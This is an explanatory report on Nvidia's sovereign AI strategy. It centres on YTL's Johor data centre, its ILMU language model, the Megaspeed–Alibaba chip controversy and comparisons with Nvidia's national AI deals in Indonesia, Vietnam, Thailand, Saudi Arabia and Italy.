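# YTL AI Cloud and Nvidia's sovereign AI strategy in Southeast Asia

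## What does Nvidia mean by sovereign AI, and why does it sell the idea to governments?

In December 2023 the Malaysian conglomerate YTL announced that it would build AI data centres in the southern state of Johor with Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's AI chips. YTL now rents out Nvidia computers there under the name YTL AI Cloud, and it offers a Malaysian language model called ILMU.

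Nvidia calls projects of this sort "sovereign AI", by which it means a country's ability to produce AI with infrastructure, data and people under its own control. It is a sales term, though many governments now use it too, and they don't all mean the same thing. Some want their citizens' data to stay in the country, while others care more about having a model that handles the national language well, wherever the computers are.

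### Chips, clouds and licences

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw video-game images, but it also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Big models need thousands of GPUs working together, so the wiring between the chips matters nearly as much as the chips. The system at YTL's site, the GB200 NVL72, is a rack that links 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to work as one machine.

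Programmers use these chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia launched in the 2000s. CUDA is free, but it runs only on Nvidia hardware. Rival chips can run the same models if someone rewrites and retunes the code, but a buyer without experienced engineers will usually pay Nvidia's price instead.

The owner of a data centre can rent out floor space or GPUs. In colocation, the owner rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own machines and decides what runs on them. A company that rents out GPUs owns the machines, chooses the customers and carries the risk that its chips lose value. If GPU rental is its main business, the industry calls it a neocloud, to distinguish it from hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. One campus can house both kinds of business, and its total megawatts don't show how much capacity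 each one uses.

Export controls also limit where Nvidia can sell its chips. The US government requires a licence to ship certain chips, or to give certain users access to them, and it applies these rules outside the United States as well. For example, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that licensed shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of data centre revenue that quarter, and that the company's forecast assumed no such revenue.

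### Seven layers of control

"Control" of an AI system can therefore mean several things, and different parties usually control different parts of the system. The table lists seven layers, each with an example of what the party controlling it can do.

| Layer | An example of control |
|---|---|
| Site and power | A national electricity company decides how many megawatts a campus gets. |
| Operator | A neocloud turns away a customer, or cuts off one that breaks its terms. |
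| Chips | The US government refuses a licence and the racks never ship. |
| Software | Nvidia ends support for an older chip in a new version of CUDA. |
| Model | A developer retires the model behind a ministry's chatbot. |
| Data and law | A court orders the operator to hand over stored records. |
| Customers | A foreign company books most of the capacity for five years, and local universities wait. |

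### Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, made the case for sovereign AI to officials at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024. He told Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, that every country needs "to own the production of their own intelligence". His reasons were largely cultural. He said a nation's data hold its language, history and common sense, and advised leaders to begin by putting these into a large language model of their own. In May 2025, when Nvidia announced a deal with the Saudi state-backed company Humain, he described AI as infrastructure that every nation needs, like electricity and the internet. At Davos in January 2026, he described language and culture as a natural resource from which each country should build its AI.

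By then Nvidia also had a more modest version of the idea. In Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held that February, Kress predicted that every country would build and operate "some parts" of its AI infrastructure. Huang moderated the claim further in August, on his last earnings call as chief executive, when he said that companies should rent strong AI wherever they can, as Nvidia itself does. But he said that every major company, "surely every country" and every start-up must also build specialised AI of its own. He added that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, had become good enough to make that possible.

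Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A nation's data encode its language, culture and history.
2. AI is infrastructure, as electricity is.
3. A country should be able to produce the infrastructure that it depends on.
4. So each country should produce its own AI.

The argument about culture is probably the most persuasive to a government whose language foreign developers neglect, but it doesn't justify building a data centre at home. A ministry could gather archives, hire linguists and adapt an open model on computers rented in another country. It would need another reason to keep the machines at home, such as secrecy or the fear that a foreign provider will cut off its access.

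The comparison with electricity is looser than it sounds. Countries build power stations, but many import the turbines, and plenty buy power from their neighbours. A turbine also runs for decades, whereas Nvidia brings out new chips every year. The industry analyst Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports a product plan that already extends to 2028. A country that wants to stay near the front has to keep buying from the supplier. Older chips can still hold their value. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (May 2026), Kress said that the rental price of the H100, a GPU from 2022, had risen 20% since January. An ageing national cluster can therefore still earn money, even if it can't train a leading model.

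Huang's argument covers data and law most directly of the seven layers, then the model. His comparison with electricity adds the site and, by implication, a local operator. He takes chips and software as given because Nvidia provides them. He also says little about customers, although a nationally owned data centre that rents all its machines to foreigners produces no national AI. On Nvidia's May call, Kress listed the layers in the company's own diagram as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. These are all things to buy, and the list also leaves out the law and who gets to use the machines.

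Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Kress would be interim chief executive. The board's chair tied the resignation to personal conduct, and Kress told investors the following week that Nvidia's commitment to its partners would not change, as Kerravala reports. Kress had been presenting the sovereign AI business to investors for years, so a change of course looks unlikely in the short run, although the board has yet to choose a permanent successor.

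### Why Nvidia wants governments as customers

Nvidia depends heavily on a few buyers. Kress said on Nvidia's February call that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over half of its data centre revenue. These customers are also the best able to do without Nvidia, since they have the money and engineers to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon have done for years.

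National projects and their local partners rarely have that option. On Nvidia's May call, Huang said there are only five or six hyperscalers, while the rest of the market consists of hundreds or thousands of buyers, in time perhaps hundreds of thousands, who "want to buy systems" and don't want to design them. He put sovereign AI clouds in this second group and said Nvidia's share of it was "very, very large".

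The pitch also helps Nvidia because a partner with local standing can open sites that would otherwise stay closed to its hardware. Land and power are scarce, but Kress said on Nvidia's August call that a country can give them to a regional cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler".

Selling to governments adds little to Nvidia's total sales for now. Kress expects supply to fall short of demand until at least the end of fiscal 2028 (January 2028), so a rack that goes to Malaysia would otherwise have gone to another customer. Nvidia benefits more from having other buyers, whose staff already know CUDA, if the hyperscalers move work to their own chips. Government demand also gives investors a reason to trust Nvidia's growth. Fortune (2026) described Kress's account of demand beyond the hyperscalers as a rebuttal to talk of an AI bubble.

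One weakness in that rebuttal is that some of the neoclouds' growth comes from hyperscalers renting extra capacity from them, as Kress herself noted in August. Nvidia books the sale to the neocloud, but the money may still come from one of the same few American companies.

Nvidia also makes its case to the US government. Kress argued in February that to keep its lead in AI computing, America must engage every developer and become the preferred platform of every commercial business, including Chinese ones. Critics of the sovereign AI pitch have noticed that Nvidia presents the same hardware to other governments as a source of national independence and to Washington as a way to extend American reach.

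### What Nvidia counts as sovereign revenue

Nvidia's published revenue table has no line for sovereign AI. Since May 2026 it has split data centre revenue into Hyperscale and ACIE ("AI clouds, industrial and enterprise"), which combines sovereign buyers with neoclouds, start-ups and ordinary companies. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Of that, $47.5 billion was ACIE and $60.1 billion Hyperscale, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

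For sovereign AI alone there are only the remarks of executives on earnings calls. Newest first, those of 2026 are:

| Call | Period | What Kress said about sovereign AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Up 35% on the previous quarter; more than tripled in a year |
| May 2026 | Quarter to April 2026 | Up more than 80% in a year |
| February 2026 | Fiscal year to January 2026 | Over $30 billion; more than tripled in a year |

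Only the February figure is a sum of money. It is about 15% of that year's $194 billion in data centre revenue, which is a large business but well below the "half" that Nvidia's executives cite for ACIE as a whole.

The growth rates are hard to reconcile. If sovereign sales in the April 2026 quarter were about 1.85 times those of a year before, a further rise of 35% would bring the July 2026 quarter to about 2.5 times the level of April 2025. Kress, however, put it at more than three times the level of July 2025. Both figures can be right if sovereign sales fell by about a sixth or more between the April and July quarters of 2025, which a few large orders could explain, or if Nvidia changed what it counts.

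Nvidia has changed the boundaries of its other revenue categories. Its May table listed ACIE revenue of $37.4 billion for the April quarter, but its August table listed $32.2 billion for the same quarter because the company had moved about $5.2 billion to Hyperscale. For fiscal 2026, it moved about $18 billion. These changes don't show that the sovereign figure changed too, but Nvidia has published no table for that figure.

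Kress said in August that the business runs "primarily through the regional neoclouds", which means most of this revenue comes from companies rather than ministries. In February she said the main customers of fiscal 2026 were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands is home to Nebius, one of the largest neoclouds, which may be why such a small country is on the list. Malaysia was not on it, but a customer's location is weak evidence of where its machines are or whom they serve.

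Nvidia expects this trend to continue. In February, Kress told investors that over the long run countries would spend on AI in proportion to their GDP. By May, Nvidia's equipment was running in nearly 40 countries.

### What a national partner gets

Nvidia's core offer is a complete system of GPUs, its own general-purpose processors, the networking that joins them and the CUDA software that runs on top. It adds reference designs, which are tested plans for laying out, powering and cooling a data centre. The current family is called DSX. Many national deals also include courses for local engineers and support for start-ups. Nvidia publishes a set of open models, Nemotron, that a partner can adapt, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share such models. Huang's August argument depends on open models, so the purchase would give Nvidia a place in a layer that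 the pitch assigns to the country.

Most of the money spent on an AI data centre can go to Nvidia. Huang estimated on the company's August call that a gigawatt of AI data centre now costs about $60 billion to build. Nvidia can receive up to $40 billion of that with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, compared with $25 billion with Blackwell.

Sometimes Nvidia helps with the financing too. It has bought shares in several neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, and in August Kress described a newer arrangement. Lenders usually want one long-term tenant for a whole data centre before they will fund it, which a neocloud with many small customers can't offer. Nvidia therefore promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum income. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the revenue above that minimum. "We get paid twice,"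 Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. Nvidia makes no loans under this scheme, and outside lenders still judge each project for themselves.

Kress calls Nvidia "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud" that owns no cloud itself. The company does have a computing service, DGX Cloud, but it runs on hardware that partners host. Nvidia is neutral in that it will sell to rival clouds and rival countries, as far as US licences allow. But it wants them all to use its chips, and where it receives a share of the revenue from renting out computing capacity, it also has an interest in who the customers are.

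The local partner provides the land, power connection, permits, building, most of the capital and the staff who run the machines. It also has to find customers, although Nvidia offers to connect it with developers who need capacity. If the country wants a model in its own language, somebody there has to collect the text and decide what the model should be good at. Kress's list of neoclouds that pair "local land, power, and operating expertise" with Nvidia's platform included Yotta in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia.

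## What did YTL and Nvidia build in Johor, and who controls and uses it?

YTL Power, the conglomerate's utilities company, announced the partnership on 8 December 2023, the day Huang met Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The companies planned to invest US$4.3 billion and open the first phase by mid-2024, according to the Reuters report in InvestKL's *Nvidia to partner Malaysia's YTL Power in $4.3 bln AI development project*. The data centre would use H100 GPUs. MIDA, the Malaysian government's investment agency, said YTL Communications, a telecoms company 60% owned by YTL Power, would own and manage it.

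The plan changed within four months, when YTL Power (2024) announced in March 2024 a new business, YTL AI Cloud, to run a supercomputer made of GB200 NVL72 racks. A year later, The Star's *YTL early adopter of Nvidia Blackwell Ultra* (2025) reported that YTL AI Cloud was a wholly owned subsidiary of YTL Power and expected its first Blackwell clusters to start operating in July 2025.

YTL announced that the site was complete on 31 October 2025, after Anwar, Huang and YTL Power's managing director, Yeoh Seok Hong, met at a summit in South Korea. It said YTL AI Cloud was now operational (Choy, 2025, *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*). That was more than a year after the date given in 2023, though the chips were a generation newer. YTL called the site Malaysia's first Nvidia-powered AI data centre, which suggests that the H100 phase never opened as a separate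 facility.

### One investment, several sums

The amounts quoted for the project overlap. The RM20 billion in SoyaCincau's *YTL and Nvidia to bring new supercomputers to Malaysia by 2024* (2023) is the US$4.3 billion plan in Malaysian ringgit. The RM10 billion figure from July 2025 is a running total, not a second deal. Yeoh Keong Hann, an executive director of YTL Power, said the company had invested about that much "to date" in data centres, GPUs and a language model, according to Bernama's *YTL Power Invests RM10 Bln In AI*.

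By mid-2025 YTL had spent at most half of the sum announced in 2023. The share may be lower, because its running total of RM10 billion includes data centres, which YTL was already building before its deal with Nvidia. In February 2023 the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2023) reported that two banks were lending RM1.1 billion to YTL DC South, another YTL Power subsidiary, towards a 48-megawatt data centre in Johor. If YTL counted that data centre in the total, less of the money went into the Nvidia project.

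YTL Power bears the cost. Neither its 2024 launch announcement nor Choy's report on the completed site mentions any investment by Nvidia, whose known role is supplier. The Malaysian government set aside RM5.9 billion for AI in its 2026 budget, but that money is for a national programme. Some public money could still reach YTL as fees, since Yeoh Seok Hong said YTL AI Cloud would host AI services for the government and citizens.

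### What "300 exaflops" means

YTL promised in March 2024 that its supercomputer would exceed 300 exaflops. An exaflop, in this usage, is a billion billion calculations a second. The company gave the speed of one rack as 1.4 exaflops, so the promise implies a number of machines:

- 300 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 214 racks
- 214 racks × 72 GPUs ≈ 15,400 GPUs

That would be a large cluster for Southeast Asia, although the biggest American ones have well over 100,000 GPUs.

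A chip works faster when it stores numbers less precisely, so YTL's speed figure depends on the precision used. At 1.4 exaflops a rack, each GPU would perform about 19 million billion calculations a second. A Blackwell GPU can do that only with 4-bit numbers, which can take just 16 values. Many of the multiplications inside a neural network can use such rough numbers, but a weather simulation needs more precise ones. The Top500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, tests machines on 64-bit numbers, and a Blackwell GPU is hundreds of times slower with those. On that test, YTL's 214 racks would probably score less than one exaflop, which the leading machine passed in 2022. The 300 exaflops that YTL said would make its system "one of the fastest supercomputers in the world" therefore can't be compared with Top500 scores.

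It is unclear how much of the promised system YTL has installed. As Choy reported it, the October 2025 announcement named the type of rack but not the number of racks or GPUs, so it confirms that a GB200 system exists in Johor but not that it has reached the promised size.

At full size, the promised supercomputer's 214 GB200 racks would need about 26 megawatts, at roughly 120 kilowatts each. Yeoh Keong Hann said in July 2025 that the campus had 200 megawatts in operation and could grow to 600. The supercomputer would take about an eighth of the capacity running then, and the rest would be available to tenants.

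### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it in Johor | Nvidia's role |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | YTL, which developed the campus and its solar plant; the grid supplies the rest | None |
| Operator | YTL AI Cloud, owned by YTL Power | Accredits YTL as a cloud partner |
| Chips | YTL owns the racks; Washington decides which chips may come | Designs and sells the GPUs and the network |
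| Software | Mostly Nvidia | Supplies CUDA and the tools that run on it |
| Model | YTL, which owns ILMU | Offers a toolkit for building language models |
| Data and law | Malaysian authorities; US export rules also apply to the chips | Must obey US rules on whom it supplies |
| Customers | YTL, within those rules | Possibly rents capacity through DGX Cloud |

YTL's control is strongest over the site, which covers 1,640 acres and includes a solar plant rated at 500 megawatts. The plant can reach that output only in strong sun and produces nothing at night, so a campus that runs around the clock also needs power from the grid.

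Besides the GPUs, YTL's 2024 design uses Nvidia's InfiniBand network to connect the racks, and the 2023 plan included NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building and adapting language models. YTL could switch builders or electricity suppliers without changing what its customers run, but replacing Nvidia would require new machines and much new software.

It is less clear whether Nvidia is also a customer. YTL said in 2024 that it would "deploy and manage" its supercomputer on DGX Cloud, and Huang called it one of the first DGX Cloud deployments of the new chips. Partners host the hardware for DGX Cloud, so Nvidia may rent racks from YTL and offer them to its own customers. Alternatively, YTL may use Nvidia's system design and sell the service itself. The 2024 announcement fits either reading and mentions no rental contract. YTL is an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which fits the second reading slightly better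 because companies in that programme sell cloud services under their own names.

How much of the cluster Nvidia rents matters for the claim of sovereignty. If Nvidia rents a large part, it decides who uses that part, and YTL is closer to a host than an independent cloud company. If Nvidia rents nothing, YTL chooses the customers but also bears the risk that machines go unused.

YTL's better-known customers seem to be tenants of the campus rather than renters of YTL's GPUs. w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025) counted global hyperscalers among the new data centre's customers, and YTL has since listed American hyperscalers among its colocation customers. Their presence is evidence of demand for land and power in Johor, but not of demand for YTL AI Cloud.

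### ILMU

The project's national model is ILMU, Malay for "knowledge". YTL AI Labs, part of YTL Power, offers it to the public through a chatbot, ILMUchat. ILMU debuted at a regional AI summit in August 2025, and YTL Power's *Malaysia Accelerates Sovereign AI Ambition* presented it as the country's first large language model. In the statement carried by TechNode Global, the company called it "Malaysian-developed and owned".

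That description makes clear who owns ILMU, but not whether YTL trained it from scratch or took an open model and trained it further on Malay text. The second approach is much cheaper and can produce a good model, but the foreign developer of the original will have determined most of what it can do. A ministry choosing a chatbot would want to know which approach YTL took. It would also want to compare ILMU's scores on Malay-language tests with those of the leading foreign models, which the description doesn't include.

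ILMU came out two months before YTL finished the Blackwell site, so its developers presumably trained the first version mostly on other computers. Malaysia apparently didn't need the new data centre to get its first model. The Johor cluster could still be useful for running ILMU and training later versions.

In June 2026 YTL AI Labs began rolling out ILMUchat to customers of Yes, a Malaysian mobile operator, according to The Star's *YTL AI Labs powers Yes to become Malaysia’s AI-first telco* (2026). Yes belongs to YTL Communications, the company that was to own the data centre under the 2023 plan. The group can therefore offer its model to many people without winning an outside customer, so ILMU's reach through Yes is weak evidence that people prefer it to foreign chatbots.

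### Chips for Alibaba at a YTL-built site

The most disputed customer in Johor is Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. On 18 November 2026 The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre that YTL built. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

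Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that the newspaper relied on five people for its account of the Johor site. According to two people, the wider arrangement began when Alibaba promised to be a customer. They said Megaspeed used that promise to raise money, then bought Nvidia chips and placed them in other companies' data centres, and that Alibaba and its customers used the chips remotely.

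YTL would have been the landlord, Speedmatrix the operator and Alibaba the user. Neither the newspaper's account of the site, as Stanciuc relates it, nor the company records Reuters later described indicate that Alibaba used YTL AI Cloud's own machines.

Remote use would not necessarily have broken US rules. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, Chinese companies could until recently reach controlled chips through foreign data centres that the rules didn't fully cover. Two people told The New York Times that chips meant for data centres of this kind were sometimes smuggled to China, but Stanciuc's account doesn't link that allegation to the YTL site specifically.

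The newspaper also reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with strong ties to China's military, but it could not establish whether the laboratory had used any of Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba called the claims "groundless" and denied doing military work.

On 1 December Reuters added details from Megaspeed's internal records, which contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. The entries total about US$13.3 billion, though this includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. One entry, from May 2025, concerns YTL DC South, the YTL subsidiary that had borrowed for a data centre in 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the terms as US$897 million for 96 megawatts over seven years, with a bank guarantee of US$300 million.

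Those terms look like colocation. They come to about US$128 million a year, or US$111 a month per kilowatt. By Huang's estimate of US$60 billion a gigawatt, a new 96-megawatt AI data centre would cost nearly US$6 billion including its machines, so US$897 million could cover space and services but hardly the GPUs as well. If the tenant stopped paying, the guarantee would cover more than two years of YTL's lost payments.

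The deal was also large compared with the national project, as its 96 megawatts are more than three times what the promised 300-exaflop supercomputer would need. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 "computing modules" with GB300 chips, a newer version of Blackwell, at a price of US$804 million. At about US$3.2 million each, these were probably whole racks. If so, this one order exceeded the 214 racks implied by YTL AI Cloud's target.

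But an entry in the records doesn't prove that machines were running. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties fulfilled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licences that the equipment might have required. The records also don't show hardware reaching China. They show Megaspeed arranging space with YTL, which makes The New York Times's account of the Johor site more plausible, but they don't confirm that Alibaba's work ran there.

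### The denials and the blacklist

YTL Power replied to the first reports on 20 November. It denied that its Johor data centres had helped to transfer Nvidia GPUs to Chinese customers and called reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue", according to Bernama's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026). The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026) also quoted the company calling them "speculative and unsubstantiated".

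The company made several further points in its defence:

- Its colocation business provides space, power, cooling and connectivity to many global customers, including US hyperscalers.
- These arrangements complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls.
- It had worked closely with Malaysia's trade ministry and met all reporting and import requirements.
- The new US rule on remote access to chips did not affect its colocation services, because it concerned companies that import GPUs or sell computing to customers in a group of restricted countries, which includes China.
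- Demand for colocation in Malaysia would continue to grow.

YTL's denial and the account of the Johor site could both be true. A landlord can rent space to Speedmatrix without transferring any chips, and Alibaba can use chips remotely while they stay in Johor. But YTL's explanation weakens the case for calling the campus sovereign AI. The more a colocation landlord leaves the machines to its tenants, the less its campus adds to Malaysian control over AI, even though a Malaysian company owns the land.

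Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policy is to comply with the controls and that it is cooperating with congressional investigations. During the controversy, Huang resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive on 23 November, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback* (2026).

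On the day of his return, the US Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List out of concern that they might divert advanced computers to unauthorised users. Organisations on the list may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. The seven include Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, but no YTL company. Apex is the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that appears in Megaspeed's records as a major customer. Alibaba disputed Apex's listing and said that it had never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

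Malaysia had responded more slowly until then. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (Chuah, 2026) reported that the authorities had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix by 10 November, although the company had reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology in the year to June 2025. The day after the US listing, the government said that MIDA would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that the trade ministry also said Malaysia would not allow anyone to use it to get around export controls and would act against lawbreakers.

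Operators have reason to follow such advice even without a Malaysian ban, because their other tenants depend on American chips. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on 3 December that DayOne, another data centre company, had cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing. If YTL's 96-megawatt agreement took effect, YTL now faces the same decision about a tenant whose capacity would equal almost half of what the whole YTL campus had running in mid-2025.

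## How do Nvidia's other national AI deals compare with Malaysia's?

Nvidia's sovereign AI partners in Southeast Asia include Indosat, an Indonesian mobile operator whose subsidiary Lintasarta rents out GPUs; FPT, a listed Vietnamese technology company; and Siam AI, a young Thai cloud company. Outside the region, Nvidia works with Humain, a state-owned AI company in Saudi Arabia, and Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator.

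The Philippines also has a project, but it is too new to compare with Malaysia's. YCO Cloud (2026) announced in September that it would install one of the country's first GB300 NVL72 clusters with Aolani, a cloud company that had signed an agreement with Nvidia a week earlier. YCO Cloud called the project "Sovereign AI infrastructure", although Aolani (2026) says it was founded in Singapore.

In the table, "not stated" marks answers missing from the announcements and press reports quoted in this section.

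| Country and partner | Who pays | Who owns and runs the machines | GPUs running | GPUs announced | Known users | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: YTL | YTL Power | YTL AI Cloud | Not stated | About 15,400, implied by the speed target | Not stated; government services planned | ILMU |
| Indonesia: Indosat | Indosat; Ooredoo of Qatar leads the next phase | Lintasarta, now; a new venture, Zankore, next | Not stated | Perhaps 100,000, implied by a 200 MW plan | Gadjah Mada University | Sahabat-AI |
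| Vietnam: FPT | Apparently FPT | FPT | About 2,000 measured, half of them in Japan; FPT advertises over 3,000 | Not stated | Over 18,000 people, in health care, IT, finance and other fields | Not stated |
| Thailand: Siam AI | Siam AI | Siam AI, in another company's data centre | Not stated | Not stated | Mahidol University, as a partner | None with the deal |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | State funds and Aramco | Humain | Not stated | Up to 600,000, some in the US; 27,000 in the newest plan | Ministry of Commerce; an unnamed US customer | ALLaM |
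| Italy: Fastweb | Not stated | Fastweb | Not stated | Not stated | Education and finance | MIIA |

### Counting the machines

YTL does not disclose how many working GPUs it has, and neither do the companies in Nvidia's other national deals, except FPT. FPT entered its machines in the TOP500 ranking, which publishes enough detail to work out the number.

TOP500's *FPT AI Factory Vietnam* lists 142,240 "cores" for the machine in Hanoi. The ranking counts the cores of the ordinary processors plus the 132 computing blocks in each H100 GPU. One of FPT's servers has two 32-core processors and eight GPUs, so:

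- 2 × 32 + 8 × 132 = 1,120 cores a server
- 142,240 ÷ 1,120 = 127 servers
- 127 × 8 = 1,016 GPUs

TOP500's *FPT AI Factory Japan* lists the sister machine near Tokyo with 48-core processors, and the same calculation gives 127 servers there too. Together the two machines would have 2,032 GPUs, close to the "up to 2,000" in OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet FPT Smart Cloud*. FPT now advertises more than 3,000.

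That is small compared with YTL's plan, but these machines have published test results. The Hanoi machine fell from 38th place in June 2025 to 53rd a year later at the same measured speed, which shows how fast such equipment ages.

Announcements in other countries mostly emphasise getting the hardware early. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Lintasarta would be the first organisation in Southeast Asia to deploy the GB200 NVL72. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, celebrated Thailand as one of the first countries in the region to receive it, according to Kaohoon International's *Siam AI Plans THB70 Billion Investment to Expand AI Infrastructure*. Neither claim is much evidence of capacity, because a company needs only one rack to be first.

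Indonesia's next phase is far larger. In August 2026 Indosat, the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo, Nokia and Nvidia launched a venture called Zankore. It aims for about 200 megawatts of GB300 racks in the first half of 2027 and eventually one gigawatt, according to w.media's *Indosat, Ooredoo, Nokia & NVIDIA partner to build 1GW AI factory* (2026). YTL's target implied 15,400 GPUs in 26 megawatts. At that density, 200 megawatts would hold nearly 120,000 GPUs. But GB300 racks draw more power and cooling takes a share, so 100,000 is a safer guess. By Huang's estimate of US$60 billion a gigawatt, the first phase would cost about US$12 billion, which probably explains why Indosat needed a foreign lead investor.

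Humain's announced targets have grown fastest. In May 2025, NVIDIA described a plan for up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000. Six months later, HUMAIN (2025) raised this to as many as 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years. The newest plan, from October 2026, covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 GPUs, or 4.5% of the 600,000 target. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain did not say whether this capacity counts towards the earlier targets.

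### Telecoms companies, often with a state behind them

Nvidia's partners are nearly always companies, often telecoms companies, which already have buildings, power, fibre and contracts with ministries. Nvidia lists Telenor in the Nordic countries, Swisscom in Switzerland, Scaleway's parent Iliad in France and Fastweb in Italy, along with Ooredoo, which is investing in AI data centres for Algeria, Kuwait, Oman and other countries. FPT and Siam AI are exceptions, and YTL is only partly a telecoms company because it has many other businesses.

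Unlike YTL, several of Nvidia's partners are state-controlled. Norway's government owns just over half of Telenor, and Qatari state bodies own most of Ooredoo. Some partners are local brands with foreign owners. Fastweb belongs to Swisscom, which is majority-owned by the Swiss government, so another country's state ultimately controls Italy's AI factory. Indosat's main owners are Ooredoo and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong.

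Siam AI makes the strongest claim to local ownership. Ratanaphon called it Thailand's only fully Thai-owned Nvidia cloud partner in Kaohoon International's *SIAM.AI CLOUD Launches Thailand’s AI Infrastructure to Drive National Digital Transformation*. But *Siam AI stands up Blackwell-based cloud node* (Shih, 2025) places its Blackwell machines in a Bangkok data centre belonging to STT GDC, a Singaporean company. YTL, by contrast, owns its site and rents part of it to others.

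In Indonesia, too, the site and the machines belong to different companies. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that Indosat's Nvidia project would use the data centres of BDx Indonesia, a joint venture of Indosat, Lintasarta and the data centre company BDx.

### Where the local models came from

Indosat's model, Sahabat-AI, works in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. According to Fortune (2025), Indosat said that all the data and GPUs used to serve it stay in Indonesia or on users' own servers. Running the model on its own servers gives a ministry more independence than using a chatbot on YTL's cloud would, because the ministry can keep running the model even after a dispute with the provider.

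Thailand built its national model outside the Siam AI deal. The country's science agency runs the LANTA supercomputer for public and private organisations, and researchers used it to develop ThaiLLM, according to the OECD's *LANTA Supercomputer* (2026). LANTA still runs on Nvidia chips, but it has only 704 A100 GPUs, which are two generations older than Blackwell. Like ILMU, ThaiLLM is evidence that a country can make a first model without the newest racks.

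Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, has its own Arabic model, ALLaM, but it also said in 2025 that it would train its chatbot with open Nemotron technology from Nvidia, which supplies its chips.

### A second chip supplier

Of the six partners, only Humain is known to have ordered AI chips from Nvidia's competitors on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported a US$10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts over five years, another with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026, and a partnership with the chip start-up Groq. EnterpriseAM reported that a joint venture with AMD and Cisco is to begin with a 100-megawatt data centre using AMD's MI450 chips. The plan was still progressing in August 2026, when *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) covered the expansion.

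Humain may already have inherited some non-Nvidia machines from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Aramco's AI assets included a data centre with 19,000 Groq chips, which run AI models but don't train them, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*.

A second supplier gives Humain bargaining power with Nvidia and could keep some of its work going if Nvidia racks run short. But the alternatives are also American, so the US government can still refuse a licence for any of them. Switching chips also requires adapting software, which is easier for large buyers to justify. Humain can spread the cost over hundreds of megawatts, while a company with FPT's 2,000 GPUs would probably spend more on engineers than it saved on chips.

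FPT has used software to gain some independence from Nvidia more cheaply. It runs its GPU cloud on its own version of OpenStack, a free program for managing data centres. The cloud still relies on Nvidia's CUDA, but FPT can change how it allocates machines and bills for them without asking Nvidia.

### State owner, private owner

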